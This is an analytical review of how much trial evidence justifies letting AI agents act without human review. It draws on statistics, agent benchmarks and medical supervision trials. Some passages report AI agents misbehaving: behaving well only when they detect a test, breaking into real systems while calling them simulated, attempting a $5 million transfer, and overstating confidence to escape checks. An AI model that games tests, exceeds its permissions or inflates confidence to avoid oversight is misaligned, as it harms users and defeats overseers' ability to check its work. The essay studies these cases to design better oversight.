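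Many safety tests for AI models are also too small to detect rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. That model would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers in a test of 313 prompts. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest test in the review has 2,100.

But the argument is much weaker when the stakes are ordinary. A busy company can collect 240 refund decisions in a few days, and an agent that is wrong 4% of the time would handle all 240 without an error only about once in 18,000 attempts.

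### Records with some mistakes in them

Requiring a perfect record can exclude good agents. An agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time should act alone when a mistake costs $500, but it has only a 30% chance of getting 240 decisions in a row right. The company could instead run about 840 trials and allow up to five errors. An agent with the threshold error rate of 1.25% would still pass only 5% of the time, while the better agent would pass about 75% of the time.

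*CORE-RL* (2026) gives similar figures for software controlling a simulated robot. Showing with 90% confidence that the software fails less than 5% of the time takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

A test can also be inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026) passes an agent only if the whole range of plausible success rates is above the required level, and fails it only if the whole range is below. In its example, an agent needs an 85% success rate, but after 50 trials its true rate could still be as low as 78.9%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". A company should then run more trials or keep checking the agent's work, depending on how valuable a clear answer would be.

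The 95% limit may be too strict. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using it in a decision "to be conservative" can backfire, and recommends using everything one knows about the likely rate. The expected-loss rule needs the average of the possible error rates, weighted by their probability, rather than an upper limit. If every error rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the average after *n* trials without an error is 1/(*n* + 2). This average falls to 1.25% after 78 trials, while the 95% limit takes about 240 trials to fall that far.

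A company that knows similar agents are rarely wrong more than 5% of the time needs even fewer trials. Hospitals can trust a trainee after a few dozen lines partly because they have seen many trainees before, and partly because a supervisor learns from how the trainee holds the needle as well as from whether the patient was harmed. If the company starts out knowing nothing, the required number of trials still rises in proportion to the stakes. A $50,000 mistake calls for about 8,000 clean trials by this method.

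### How a clean record can mislead

The arithmetic holds only if the trials are like the agent's real work. Suppose an agent is never wrong about ordinary refunds but gets a fifth of foreign-currency refunds wrong. If one real refund in ten is in a foreign currency, its error rate at work is 2%. If the company tested it only on ordinary refunds, even 24,000 trials without an error would not reveal the problem. Zhu and Cai list live permissions and changing interfaces among the things that published tests of agents typically miss. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that a statistical guarantee about an agent holds only under assumptions that the audit behind it doesn't test. One of these is that the results carry over to the new setting.

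Trials also have to be independent. If a company runs 24 cases ten times each and the agent always repeats its first answer, the 240 results count as only 24, and the limit on the error rate is about 12%, not 1.25%. If the agent's answers vary, the repeats add some evidence, but less than new cases would. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers count trials in different ways. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used directly in the rule of three.

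Someone also has to notice the agent's mistakes. When a drug is reported to have caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If reviewers find only 80% of an agent's mistakes, the company needs 300 trials with no detected mistakes to support an error rate of at most 1.25%. It may also have to wait, because a customer might take weeks to complain about a wrong refund.

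Even a good test goes out of date when the agent or its work changes. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) models a running estimate of an agent's success rate. New results move the estimate towards the true rate, and as old results expire, it moves back towards a starting assumption. If the starting assumption is that the agent always fails, and new evidence arrives five times as fast as old evidence expires, an agent that is right 80% of the time gets an estimate of 67%. A perfect agent gets only 83%. The refund company requires 98.75% when a mistake costs $500, and a perfect agent's estimate would reach that only if new evidence arrived 79 times as fast as old evidence expired. A less pessimistic starting assumption would raise the estimate, but the agent's permission would then rest partly on that assumption.

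More trials don't help if an agent behaves well only when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test ended. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have kept producing low readings. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on real roads.

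An agent's belief that it is in a test can also make it behave worse. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems repeatedly stated that their targets were simulated. In either case, the remedy is to examine a random sample of the agent's real work without revealing which actions are in the sample. This works for mistakes that people can still fix, but it would be a reckless way to find out whether an agent misuses dangerous access.

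### What researchers have measured in AI agents

The 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which released them between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The study has twelve measures in four groups:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
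- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds when the researchers reword the request, change the format of the data or make a tool fail.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how much harm this does.

One way to score how consistent an agent's results are is to take its success rate *p* on each task, calculate (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, and average these values across tasks. An agent that always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of success at every task scores only 0.04. Both fail 40% of the time, but a company could give the consistent agent only the tasks it can do.

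Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability, which combines the first three groups, improved only slightly. It improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA. The newest models broke fewer rules, but consistency changed little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failing tools well, but several did much worse when a GAIA request was reworded.

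Agents became more accurate, so their error rates fell. But their reliability improved slowly, which makes past success a poorer guide to what an agent will do next, especially when a customer phrases a request in a new way.

The study also illustrates how little a test can establish about one agent. Even if an agent had succeeded at all 26 airline tasks every time, its error rate on other tasks of the same kind could be nearly 11%. After a perfect score on the 165 GAIA tasks, its error rate could still be as high as 1.8%, which is above the refund company's threshold. Comparing models takes less evidence, though the ranking could change with other tasks or different software around the models.

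More recent work is mixed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied the same measures to agents that try to reproduce published research, and found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that accuracy and consistency must eventually converge, because an agent that is always right is always consistent. But *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that models were still unevenly reliable on elementary questions, and a small slip of that kind can ruin a longer task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

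### Competence at one task and not another

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

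OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not explain all of the rise. The figures also count an agent that gets stuck and stops as a failure, so not every failure is a harmful mistake. Even so, a single average for these agents would be badly wrong about both kinds of work, and a company that relied on it could check the monitoring too much and the code too little.

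An agent therefore has to show competence in each kind of work separately, which multiplies the evidence required. One with ten kinds of work needs 240 clean trials in each, or 2,400 in all, before it can do everything alone at $500 stakes. For work that comes up once a week, 240 trials would take more than four years.

Evidence from one task sometimes carries over to another. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a statistical method for separating overall differences between agents from differences specific to one agent on one task. A company can reasonably combine an agent's results across tasks if that agent is better than another at nearly everything, but the gap between 79% and 25% suggests that OpenAI shouldn't.

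### Success with and without correction

A supervised agent's results depend partly on its supervisor. In Azevedo's example, an agent gets 66.7% of its work right and a reviewer corrects 70% of the errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. Anyone who judges the agent by the finished work will overestimate its accuracy by 35%. Azevedo calls this *masking*, and argues that permission to act alone should depend only on the agent's success before correction.

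Masking can also hide a decline. If the agent's own success rate fell from 66.7% to 50%, the share of finished work that was right would fall only from 90% to 85%. The company would see a drop of five percentage points instead of nearly seventeen. Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations, but this part of it is simple arithmetic.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Counting every success would therefore give more than twice the number that the agents achieved alone. Some of those interventions may have added a new request instead of correcting a mistake, so the agents might have managed a few of these tasks without them.

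*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* finds a related fault in rules that promote an agent after ten approvals in a row and restart the count after each rejection. The final count includes only approved actions, however many the reviewer rejected earlier. Requiring a longer run doesn't fully solve this, because an agent that is wrong 2% of the time would still get 240 actions right in a row after about 6,300 attempts on average, or two months at 100 a day. The company should count all attempts, including those before the last rejection.

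A company can easily save what a software agent proposed before the reviewer sees it and compare that with the final decision, so nobody has to let a mistake through to learn what the agent would have done. Keeping such a record is much harder in an operating theatre, because a consultant's quiet "a little to the left" changes what the trainee does and is rarely recorded.

### What a trial period is worth

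A trial period gives the company information about an agent's error rate, and the company can estimate how much of that information is worth collecting. Suppose a new agent is equally likely to be wrong 0.5% or 4% of the time, and the company expects it to handle 10,000 refunds. Each mistake costs $500, and checks cost the same and catch the same share of mistakes as before. Compared with checking every refund, letting the agent act alone saves $3 per refund if its error rate is 0.5% and loses $11 if it is 4%. Without more information, the company should check every refund, because the average of the two error rates is 2.25%, and at that rate letting the agent act alone loses $4 per refund.

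The company can instead check the first few hundred refunds, count the mistakes that the reviewer finds, and then decide.

| Length of trial | The agent then acts alone if the reviewer found | Chance the better agent passes | Chance the worse agent passes | Expected saving over 10,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 refunds | No mistakes | 67% | 4% | $7,800 |
| 300 refunds | 3 or fewer | 97% | 1% | $13,400 |
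| 1,000 refunds | 12 or fewer | Over 99% | Under 0.1% | $13,500 |

Knowing the error rate from the start would be worth $15,000, so a trial of 300 refunds gets most of the benefit. The longest trial almost always identifies the agent correctly, but it gains little more because the company pays to check a good agent for longer. The trial adds almost no cost, since the company would have checked those refunds anyway. A business with only 500 refunds to process would save less than $300 from the 300-refund trial, so it might not run one.

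Information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. If a mistake costs $100, the right decision about autonomy is the same for both of these agents, and this is also true if a mistake costs $50,000. In either case, a trial would be worth nothing for deciding about autonomy, though it could still help the company choose between agents. To justify a trial when a mistake costs $50,000, the company would need some reason to think the agent might be wrong less than once in 8,000 actions.

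### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Supporters of both views could agree on an experiment. A company would take several agents that do the same work and fix the acceptable error rate and the number of trials in advance, as *Bounding the Black Box* recommends for regulators. It would record what each agent proposed on a random sample of real cases, before any correction. Whatever the results, it would then let all of the agents act alone on work where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. Independent auditors would examine a hidden sample of that work for several months, including after any change of model.

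If the agents that did well in the trials later made far fewer mistakes than the others, the company would have good reason to use trial results when deciding how much autonomy to give an agent. If the two groups made mistakes at similar rates, or a single update changed which group did better, the company would do better to set its limits by the stakes alone. The result would apply only to the kind of work tested. Nobody could responsibly run the same experiment where a single mistake might kill someone, so the evidence there would have to come from near misses, simulations and knowledge of how the agent works.

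## Whether agents know when they are likely to be wrong

The agent that is wrong 4% of the time could act alone on most of its work because it flagged a tenth of its cases as doubtful, and those cases contained 35 of its 40 errors. If its flags were less accurate and caught only 30 of the 40, 10 errors would go unflagged instead of 5.

| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 30 | 30% |
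| Not flagged | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |

The error rate among the unflagged cases is still slightly below the 1.25% threshold, so the agent may act alone on them. If the flags had caught 28 errors instead of 30, that rate would have been 1.3%, and the company should have checked those cases too. Even with 30 caught, the company gains only $500, because it saves $4,500 on checks but loses $4,000 to eight extra uncorrected mistakes.

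The flags work because the agent has good discrimination, even if its calibration is poor. If it reported 90% confidence in the flagged cases, where it is right only 70% of the time, a supervisor who kept count could learn to read "90%" as 70%. A supervisor with good records can often correct for poor calibration, but not for poor discrimination.

Rabanser and colleagues score discrimination by comparing successes with failures in pairs. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The agent in the example scores about 0.84. If it scored 0.64 and still flagged a tenth of its cases, it would catch only about 15 of its 40 errors, and 2.8% of the unflagged cases would be wrong.

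### What doctors know about themselves

Doctors are not very good at judging their own competence. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an exam or a supervisor's rating. Of 20 comparisons, 13 showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one. For example, Young and colleagues asked 50 Australian general practitioners to rate how well they could explain terms from evidence-based medicine, then had them explain the terms. Their explanations were rarely as good as their ratings implied, and never better.

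In seven comparisons, doctors' self-assessments agreed better with other measures. For instance, doctors who thought they worked well with patients from other cultures tended to have more satisfied patients. Davis and colleagues warn that many of the studies were weak.

Several studies found that the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones were the least accurate at judging their own skill. The rating scale could explain part of this, since someone at the bottom has more room to overrate herself than to underrate herself. But later ratings of 62 surgical residents showed a similar pattern even after a correction for measurement error, with the lowest-performing quarter overestimating their skills and the top quarter underestimating theirs.

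The review left out studies of what doctors believed about particular patients. That is a large gap when the question is flagging, because a doctor can overrate her general skill at diagnosis and still be right to feel unsure about one odd rash. The review is therefore a good reason not to let trainees decide for themselves when they are ready for independence, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they can pick out the cases a supervisor should see.

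A trainee who recognises such a case also has to speak up. Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'*, studied teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine and described trainees as reluctant to ask for help unless they thought it absolutely necessary. A companion study, *Preserving Professional Credibility*, combined 216 hours of observation with 36 interviews built around filmed scenes, and found that trainees weighed their own credibility as well as the patient's needs when deciding whether to ask for help.

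*Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research, reports that trainees worry they will lose trust, autonomy or reputation if they ask for help at the wrong moment. Trainees are less likely to call a supervisor who grumbled about an earlier call, though perhaps only when the need for help isn't clear-cut, which is when the supervisor depends most on the trainee's own doubts. *With a grain of salt?* (Sturman, Jorm and Parker, 2020) likewise found, in focus groups with Australian general practice trainees, that supervisors' responses affect later requests for help. Embarrassment may matter less than these findings suggest, since general practice trainees who felt uncomfortable asking in front of patients were not clearly less likely to ask.

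### What AI agents know about themselves

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested Llama models, GPT models up to GPT 5.1 and Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5. Each model estimated beforehand its chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family.

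In a second experiment, the models received a series of nine coding contracts and could accept or refuse each one. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, and the researchers chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models' choices made sense given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began refusing about half the contracts. Its profits rose even though it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT 4.1 went on accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost nothing.

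An agent can therefore apply the expected-loss rule correctly and still act alone too often, because it puts a wrong estimate into it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* proves that the extra loss from a junior agent's decisions about when to escalate depends on how badly calibrated its estimates are, and concludes that improving the estimates helps more than refining the rule.

People may not be much better than models at knowing when they are likely to be wrong. Barkan and colleagues did not test people themselves, but they cite Cash and colleagues, who gave people and models trivia questions and questions about hand-drawn pictures. The models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as the people did, or better.

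Longer tasks gave worse results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 software problems that typically required changes to several files. One copy of a model wrote a fix, and another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance that the fix worked. The researchers also collected estimates made before any work began and estimates from reviewers told to look for bugs first.

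| | Fixes that worked | Average estimate, after the work | Discrimination, before the work | Discrimination, after the work | Discrimination, after hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All of these scores are well below the 0.84 in the flagging example. Seeing the finished fix seemed to make discrimination slightly worse, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring, but with only 100 tasks this could be chance. Asking several models wouldn't have solved the problem. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the work began on whether a fix would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

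Hunting for bugs made GPT less confident, but by about the same amount for good fixes as for bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration by adjusting GPT's ordinary estimates to match its known results, just as a supervisor might read "90%" as 70%. This cut the average gap between confidence and success to one percentage point, but it didn't help anyone tell a good fix from a bad one.

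These tasks were much harder than ordinary refunds, and a company would normally let a reviewer run the code. Even so, the scores are a reason not to assume that an agent will be less confident when it is wrong.

### Knowing when to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' actions rather than their reported confidence. It used 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, that means the agent should refuse or ask. The 17 models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, they acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and stopped correctly in 59.1% of those where they should have refused or asked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

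Models tended to stop less accurately where they acted more accurately, but the correlation was weak (−0.25 across 136 combinations of model and problem type). It doesn't show that more capable models are worse at stopping, because some of it probably comes from the problems themselves. On problems that tested contradictory instructions, for example, models did very well on the normal version and badly on the contradictory one.

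Individual models differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly 91.7% of the time and stopped correctly 43.6% of the time, while Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, whereas newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping. Evidently, more capable models can be either better or worse at stopping.

The models were also hardly more likely to refuse when the stakes were higher. They refused in 63% of the cases where acting would change something, such as sending money, and in 62% of those where the user only wanted information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a simulated bank account, and only a lack of funds stopped them. When a problem appeared partway through a job, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the warning. An organisation that lets an agent decide when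 to stop therefore can't assume that the agent will be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. This is a good argument for outside limits on the most harmful actions.

Training may help agents predict when they will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. At each step of a text game about household chores, the model reported its chance of eventually succeeding, and training rewarded reports that matched the outcome. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to under 12.

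Much of that improvement came from the model learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful games, and the model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A model that assigned 6% confidence to every step would have been even better calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for telling successful games from failed ones. Discrimination in the first few steps improved more modestly, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

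The trained model was better at recognising which tasks it would fail. In this game it didn't get better at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, though there was some sign of this improvement in a second game. Recognising hard tasks helps a company decide which ones to hand over, while noticing a failing attempt would help a supervisor decide when to step in.

None of these four studies tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 or anything later, so newer models may know their limits better.

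### When confidence earns autonomy

If an agent's refund decisions are reviewed when it reports 96% confidence but not when it reports 99%, an agent that benefits from acting alone can gain by overstating its confidence. Trainees face a similar problem when admitting doubt might reduce their independence, although supervisors also say they trust trainees who know their limits.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, work out when overstating pays. Suppose an agent reports a probability *r* of being right, and its developers penalise it by (1 − *r*)² if it is right and *r*² if it is wrong. The largest possible penalty is one point, for being certain and wrong. This rule rewards honesty. If the true probability is *p*, reporting *r* instead adds an average of (*r* − *p*)² to the penalty, so the agent does best by reporting *p*. Now add a bonus, *b*, for any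 report that reaches the threshold *t*, above which nobody checks the action. An agent below the threshold gains by overstating whenever

*b* > (*t* − *p*)²

In the refund example, the threshold *t* is 98.75%. An agent with a 96% chance of being right gains by overstating that chance if acting alone is worth more than 0.00076 points, which is less than a thousandth of the largest penalty. An agent with a 70% chance gains only if acting alone is worth more than 0.083 points. The incentive to overstate is therefore strongest just below the threshold. Training that gives credit for completed actions but not for blocked ones can favour inflated reports, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

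The trilemma concerns three goals: always choosing the most useful action, always reporting confidence honestly and always acting without a check. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can achieve all three if, on some tasks, the most useful action's chance of success is below the threshold. An honest report on such a task leads to a check, which the agent can avoid only by overstating its confidence or choosing a safer, less useful action. The trilemma is less troubling than this incentive to overstate, because it comes close to restating what a threshold is for. A supervisor who wants to check doubtful actions doesn't want the agent to have full autonomy.

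The model assumes that the agent knows its exact chance of success and the supervisor doesn't. The agents in the experiments plainly didn't know theirs, and Lovén and colleagues show that some common kinds of training would push reported confidence upwards anyway. The theorem also requires the agent to report honestly on each action separately. If confidence only has to match results on average, an agent that is right 99% of the time could report 99% for every action and never be checked. Its reports would be well calibrated but wouldn't distinguish the actions likely to fail from the rest.

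A supervisor who expects agents to exaggerate their chance of being right can require a higher reported probability. With a bonus of 0.01, an agent will overstate its chance by up to ten percentage points. To approve only actions that are at least 80% likely to be right, which is the correct standard when a mistake costs about $31, the supervisor should therefore require a report of 90%. This approach fails at high stakes, where the supervisor most needs honest reports. When a mistake costs $500, the standard is 98.75%, and even requiring a report of 100% would let through actions with only a 90% chance of being right. Heavier penalties could restore honest screening, but the largest penalty would have to be at least 6,400 times the value of acting alone.

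Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive on Qwen2.5-7B with 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model answered each question up to 32 times, and a program picked the answer with the best total of calibration penalty and bonus. They inferred confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, because its stated confidence was nearly always 100%. Choosing from 32 answers halved the calibration penalty when there was no bonus, but with the largest bonus the penalty was 41% higher than with none. On questions the model got right less than 70% of the time, 66% of the chosen answers had confidence at or just above a 70% threshold, compared with 19% without selection. Two other small models gave similar results.

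This is weaker support than it looks, because the program applied the same formula as the theory and so was bound to favour answers that cleared the threshold whenever the model produced any. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether a model would learn to overstate if its training included such a bonus.

One of their two remedies is to decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone, pass everything else to someone competent, and enforce these limits from outside the agent. This resembles the fixed ceiling that Zhang and Zhang propose. The agent would still gain by overstating its confidence, so the remedy works only if the limits are enforced.

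The other remedy is to get the confidence estimate from a separate critic that developers reward only for accuracy. The critic then gets no reward for letting an action go ahead, but it still has to know as much about the action as the agent does and be able to tell correct actions from incorrect ones. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were roughly this kind of critic. They weren't rewarded for approving fixes but were still far too confident. Using a different model as the reviewer wouldn't reliably have helped, since GPT favoured its own fixes but Gemini favoured GPT's.

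### Testing the flags

A company could test an agent's flags by checking a hidden random sample of the cases it did not flag. Under the earlier standard of at most five errors in 840 cases, the agent whose flags catch 30 of its 40 errors would pass only about 10% of the time, even though its error rate on unflagged cases is below the threshold. If the flags caught 35, it would pass about two-thirds of the time. An agent's flags therefore have to be well above the minimum standard to be likely to pass a test of this size.

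A separate experiment is needed to test whether agents overstate their confidence when doing so could earn them autonomy. Researchers could train two copies of a current model on the same tasks and penalise both for inaccurate confidence, but use only one copy's confidence to determine which of its actions need approval. They would then compare the copies' reports on new cases. If the copy that could earn autonomy reported higher confidence without being right more often, supervisors would need to get their estimates from a source other than the acting agent. If the reports matched and the flags also passed the hidden check, a company would have good reason to use the agent's own flags to choose which cases a person reviews.

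## Whether supervision prevents the losses it is meant to prevent

All three views assume that checking an agent's work helps. The reviewer in the refund example has so far missed a fifth of the mistakes but has never overturned a correct decision. Real reviewers sometimes do, for instance by refusing a refund that the agent was right to pay.

### When a check does harm

Let *f* be the probability that a supervisor overrules a right action, and *M* the cost of doing so. A fraction 1 − *e* of the agent's actions are right, so supervision costs an extra (1 − *e*)*fM* per action on average. Checking is now worthwhile only when

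*edL* > *c* + (1 − *e*)*fM*

and the threshold error rate becomes

*e*\* = (*c* + *fM*) / (*dL* + *fM*)

Suppose the reviewer overrules 2% of right actions, and each of these costs $500, as much as an uncorrected mistake.

| Effect of checking 1,000 actions | Agent wrong 0.5% of the time | Agent wrong 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected | 4 | 32 |
| Right actions overruled | About 20 | About 19 |
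| Losses prevented | $2,000 | $16,000 |
| Harm from overruling | $9,950 | $9,600 |
| Cost of checking | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Net result | $12,950 worse | $1,400 better |

Each check of the better agent saves $2 and causes about $10 of harm, so the company would lose money even if the reviewer worked for free. For the worse agent, review still saves slightly more than it costs. The error rate above which review is worth its cost has risen from 1.25% to 3.7%.

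Overruling a right action often does much less harm than letting a mistake through. A customer who is wrongly refused can complain and get the money a week later. But a patient may not get a second chance if a consultant cancels a treatment that the trainee was right to start.

| Cost of an uncorrected mistake | Cost of overruling a right action | Threshold error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $50 | 1.5% |
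| $500 | $500 | 3.7% |
| $50,000 | $500 | 0.037% |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 2.5% |

The last row is a problem for the stakes-only view. When a mistake cost $50,000 and overruling did no harm, both agents were worth checking. If wrongly overruling the agent also costs $50,000, each check of the better agent prevents $200 in losses but does $995 of harm. Raising both costs further doesn't make checking worthwhile, because the harm grows in proportion to the benefit.

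The supervisor's competence therefore matters as well as the agent's. When both kinds of error do equal harm, a check helps only if *d*/*f*, how many times as likely the supervisor is to overrule a wrong action as a right one, is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, the number of right actions for every wrong one. This is true even if the check takes no time or money. As the agent improves, the supervisor therefore has to become more discerning for checks to keep helping. This reviewer's ratio is 40, which is high enough for an agent that gets 24 actions right for each one it gets wrong, but not for an agent that gets 199 right.

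A company could instead require a second reviewer to agree before anyone overrules the agent. If the second reviewer is as good as the first and judges independently, together they correct 64% of mistakes and overrule only 0.04% of right actions. At $50,000 stakes, checking the better agent then prevents $160 in losses per action and causes about $20 in losses, and the checking costs little more than the original $5. Some cases would probably confuse both reviewers, so the real gain would be smaller.

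### Trials of closer supervision

Randomised trials in hospitals can measure whether supervision helps overall, even though they don't usually count how often a senior doctor overrules a good decision. This is because the harm from overruling good decisions affects the same patients as the benefit from correcting bad ones.

*Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors* (Finn, Metlay and Chang, 2018) reports a trial of closer supervision on the general wards of a large American teaching hospital. Over nine months, 22 senior doctors worked under two arrangements in random order. They either joined the residents' morning rounds for patients already in hospital, or stayed away and discussed those patients later in the day. Under both arrangements, they saw new patients with the residents. According to the trial's record on MedPath, five research nurses searched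 medical records, incident reports and pharmacy logs for errors, and four doctors who didn't know which arrangement was in force classified what the nurses found.

The trial found 91.1 errors per 1,000 patient-days with a senior doctor on rounds and 107.6 without one. That is 15% fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,259 patients, the results are compatible with anything from roughly 40% fewer errors to 10% more, so the trial doesn't show that closer supervision has no effect.

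There was clearer evidence of harm to training. When the senior doctor joined rounds, first-year residents spoke for 55 minutes instead of 64, and the proportion who felt autonomous fell from 91% to 72%. Ciarkowski, a hospital doctor who summarised the trial, notes that it took place in a single programme that emphasises residents' autonomy. Its residents may have needed less help than most.

Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) studied sicker patients in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*. For each week of a year, they randomly decided whether a senior intensive-care specialist at a Philadelphia hospital would stay in the unit all night or take calls from home. Three residents were on duty either way. Among 1,598 patients, 19% of those with a specialist present on their first night died in the unit, compared with 18% of the others. Length of stay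 hardly differed between the two groups.

A specialist's presence made no clear difference to how long patients stayed, even in the months when the residents were least experienced. If presence helped mainly by compensating for inexperience, some benefit should have appeared then, though that period lasted only about ten weeks. The trial could also have missed a valuable effect, since its results, after adjustment for how ill the patients were, are compatible with 10% fewer deaths, or nearly two lives saved for every 100 patients.

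Doctors in both trials tended to think closer supervision improved care. On the general wards, all the senior doctors rated the quality of care favourably when they had joined the rounds, compared with 80% when they hadn't. Most of the intensive-care residents who answered a survey also thought the night specialists helped. Supervisors' impressions that they were useful seem to be weak evidence that supervision improves care.

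Neither trial compared supervision with no supervision. On nights when the Philadelphia specialists were at home, they typically took two calls. The trials therefore suggest only that a senior doctor's presence adds little when capable residents can get advice by phone and ask for it. Kerlin and colleagues warn that hospitals with weaker daytime staffing or less well-trained residents might benefit from that presence.

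Patients may do worse when residents wait too long for help. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* is a retrospective study of residents' cases in three Taiwanese hospitals. Patients did no worse when residents worked alone for 30 minutes to two hours, but more returned to hospital when residents worked alone for longer. Difficult cases take longer, however, so the delay may not have caused the extra visits.

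### Operations without a senior surgeon

Far larger studies have compared operations that residents performed with and without a senior surgeon scrubbed in (washed, gowned and ready to operate). *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes* (Oliver, Kunac and colleagues, 2022) included 138,750 operations in American veterans' hospitals in which no senior surgeon scrubbed in. Patients in these operations died at about the same rate, and had about as many complications, as patients in comparable operations where a senior surgeon had scrubbed in.

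The senior surgeons chose when to stand back, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that their help is unnecessary. Oliver and colleagues matched the operations without a scrubbed senior surgeon to similar ones with one. Their comparison shows what would have happened if senior surgeons had scrubbed for operations where they thought it unnecessary, but not what would happen if they stood back from the operations they scrubbed for.

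In *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*, Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues studied 862,425 operations from the same hospitals. They estimated that when supervising surgeons chose to scrub in, there were 14.2% fewer deaths and 7.9% fewer complications than if they had not. This may have prevented 13,700 deaths over 15 years, or about one for every 430 operations. However, the reduction in deaths could be as small as 0.3%, and the estimate relies on statistical adjustment because the operations without a scrubbed surgeon were simpler, scoring 13.6 on a complexity scale compared with 19.0 for the rest.

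The two findings are compatible if surgeons are good at judging when a resident needs them. In that case, making surgeons scrub for every operation would save few lives, but keeping them out of every operation could cause many deaths. The surgeons who made these choices knew both the resident and the patient, so the findings fit the competence view better than a rule based only on the operation. They provide little evidence about complete independence, because the surgeon was in the room for nine out of ten operations in which they didn't scrub, and close by for the rest.

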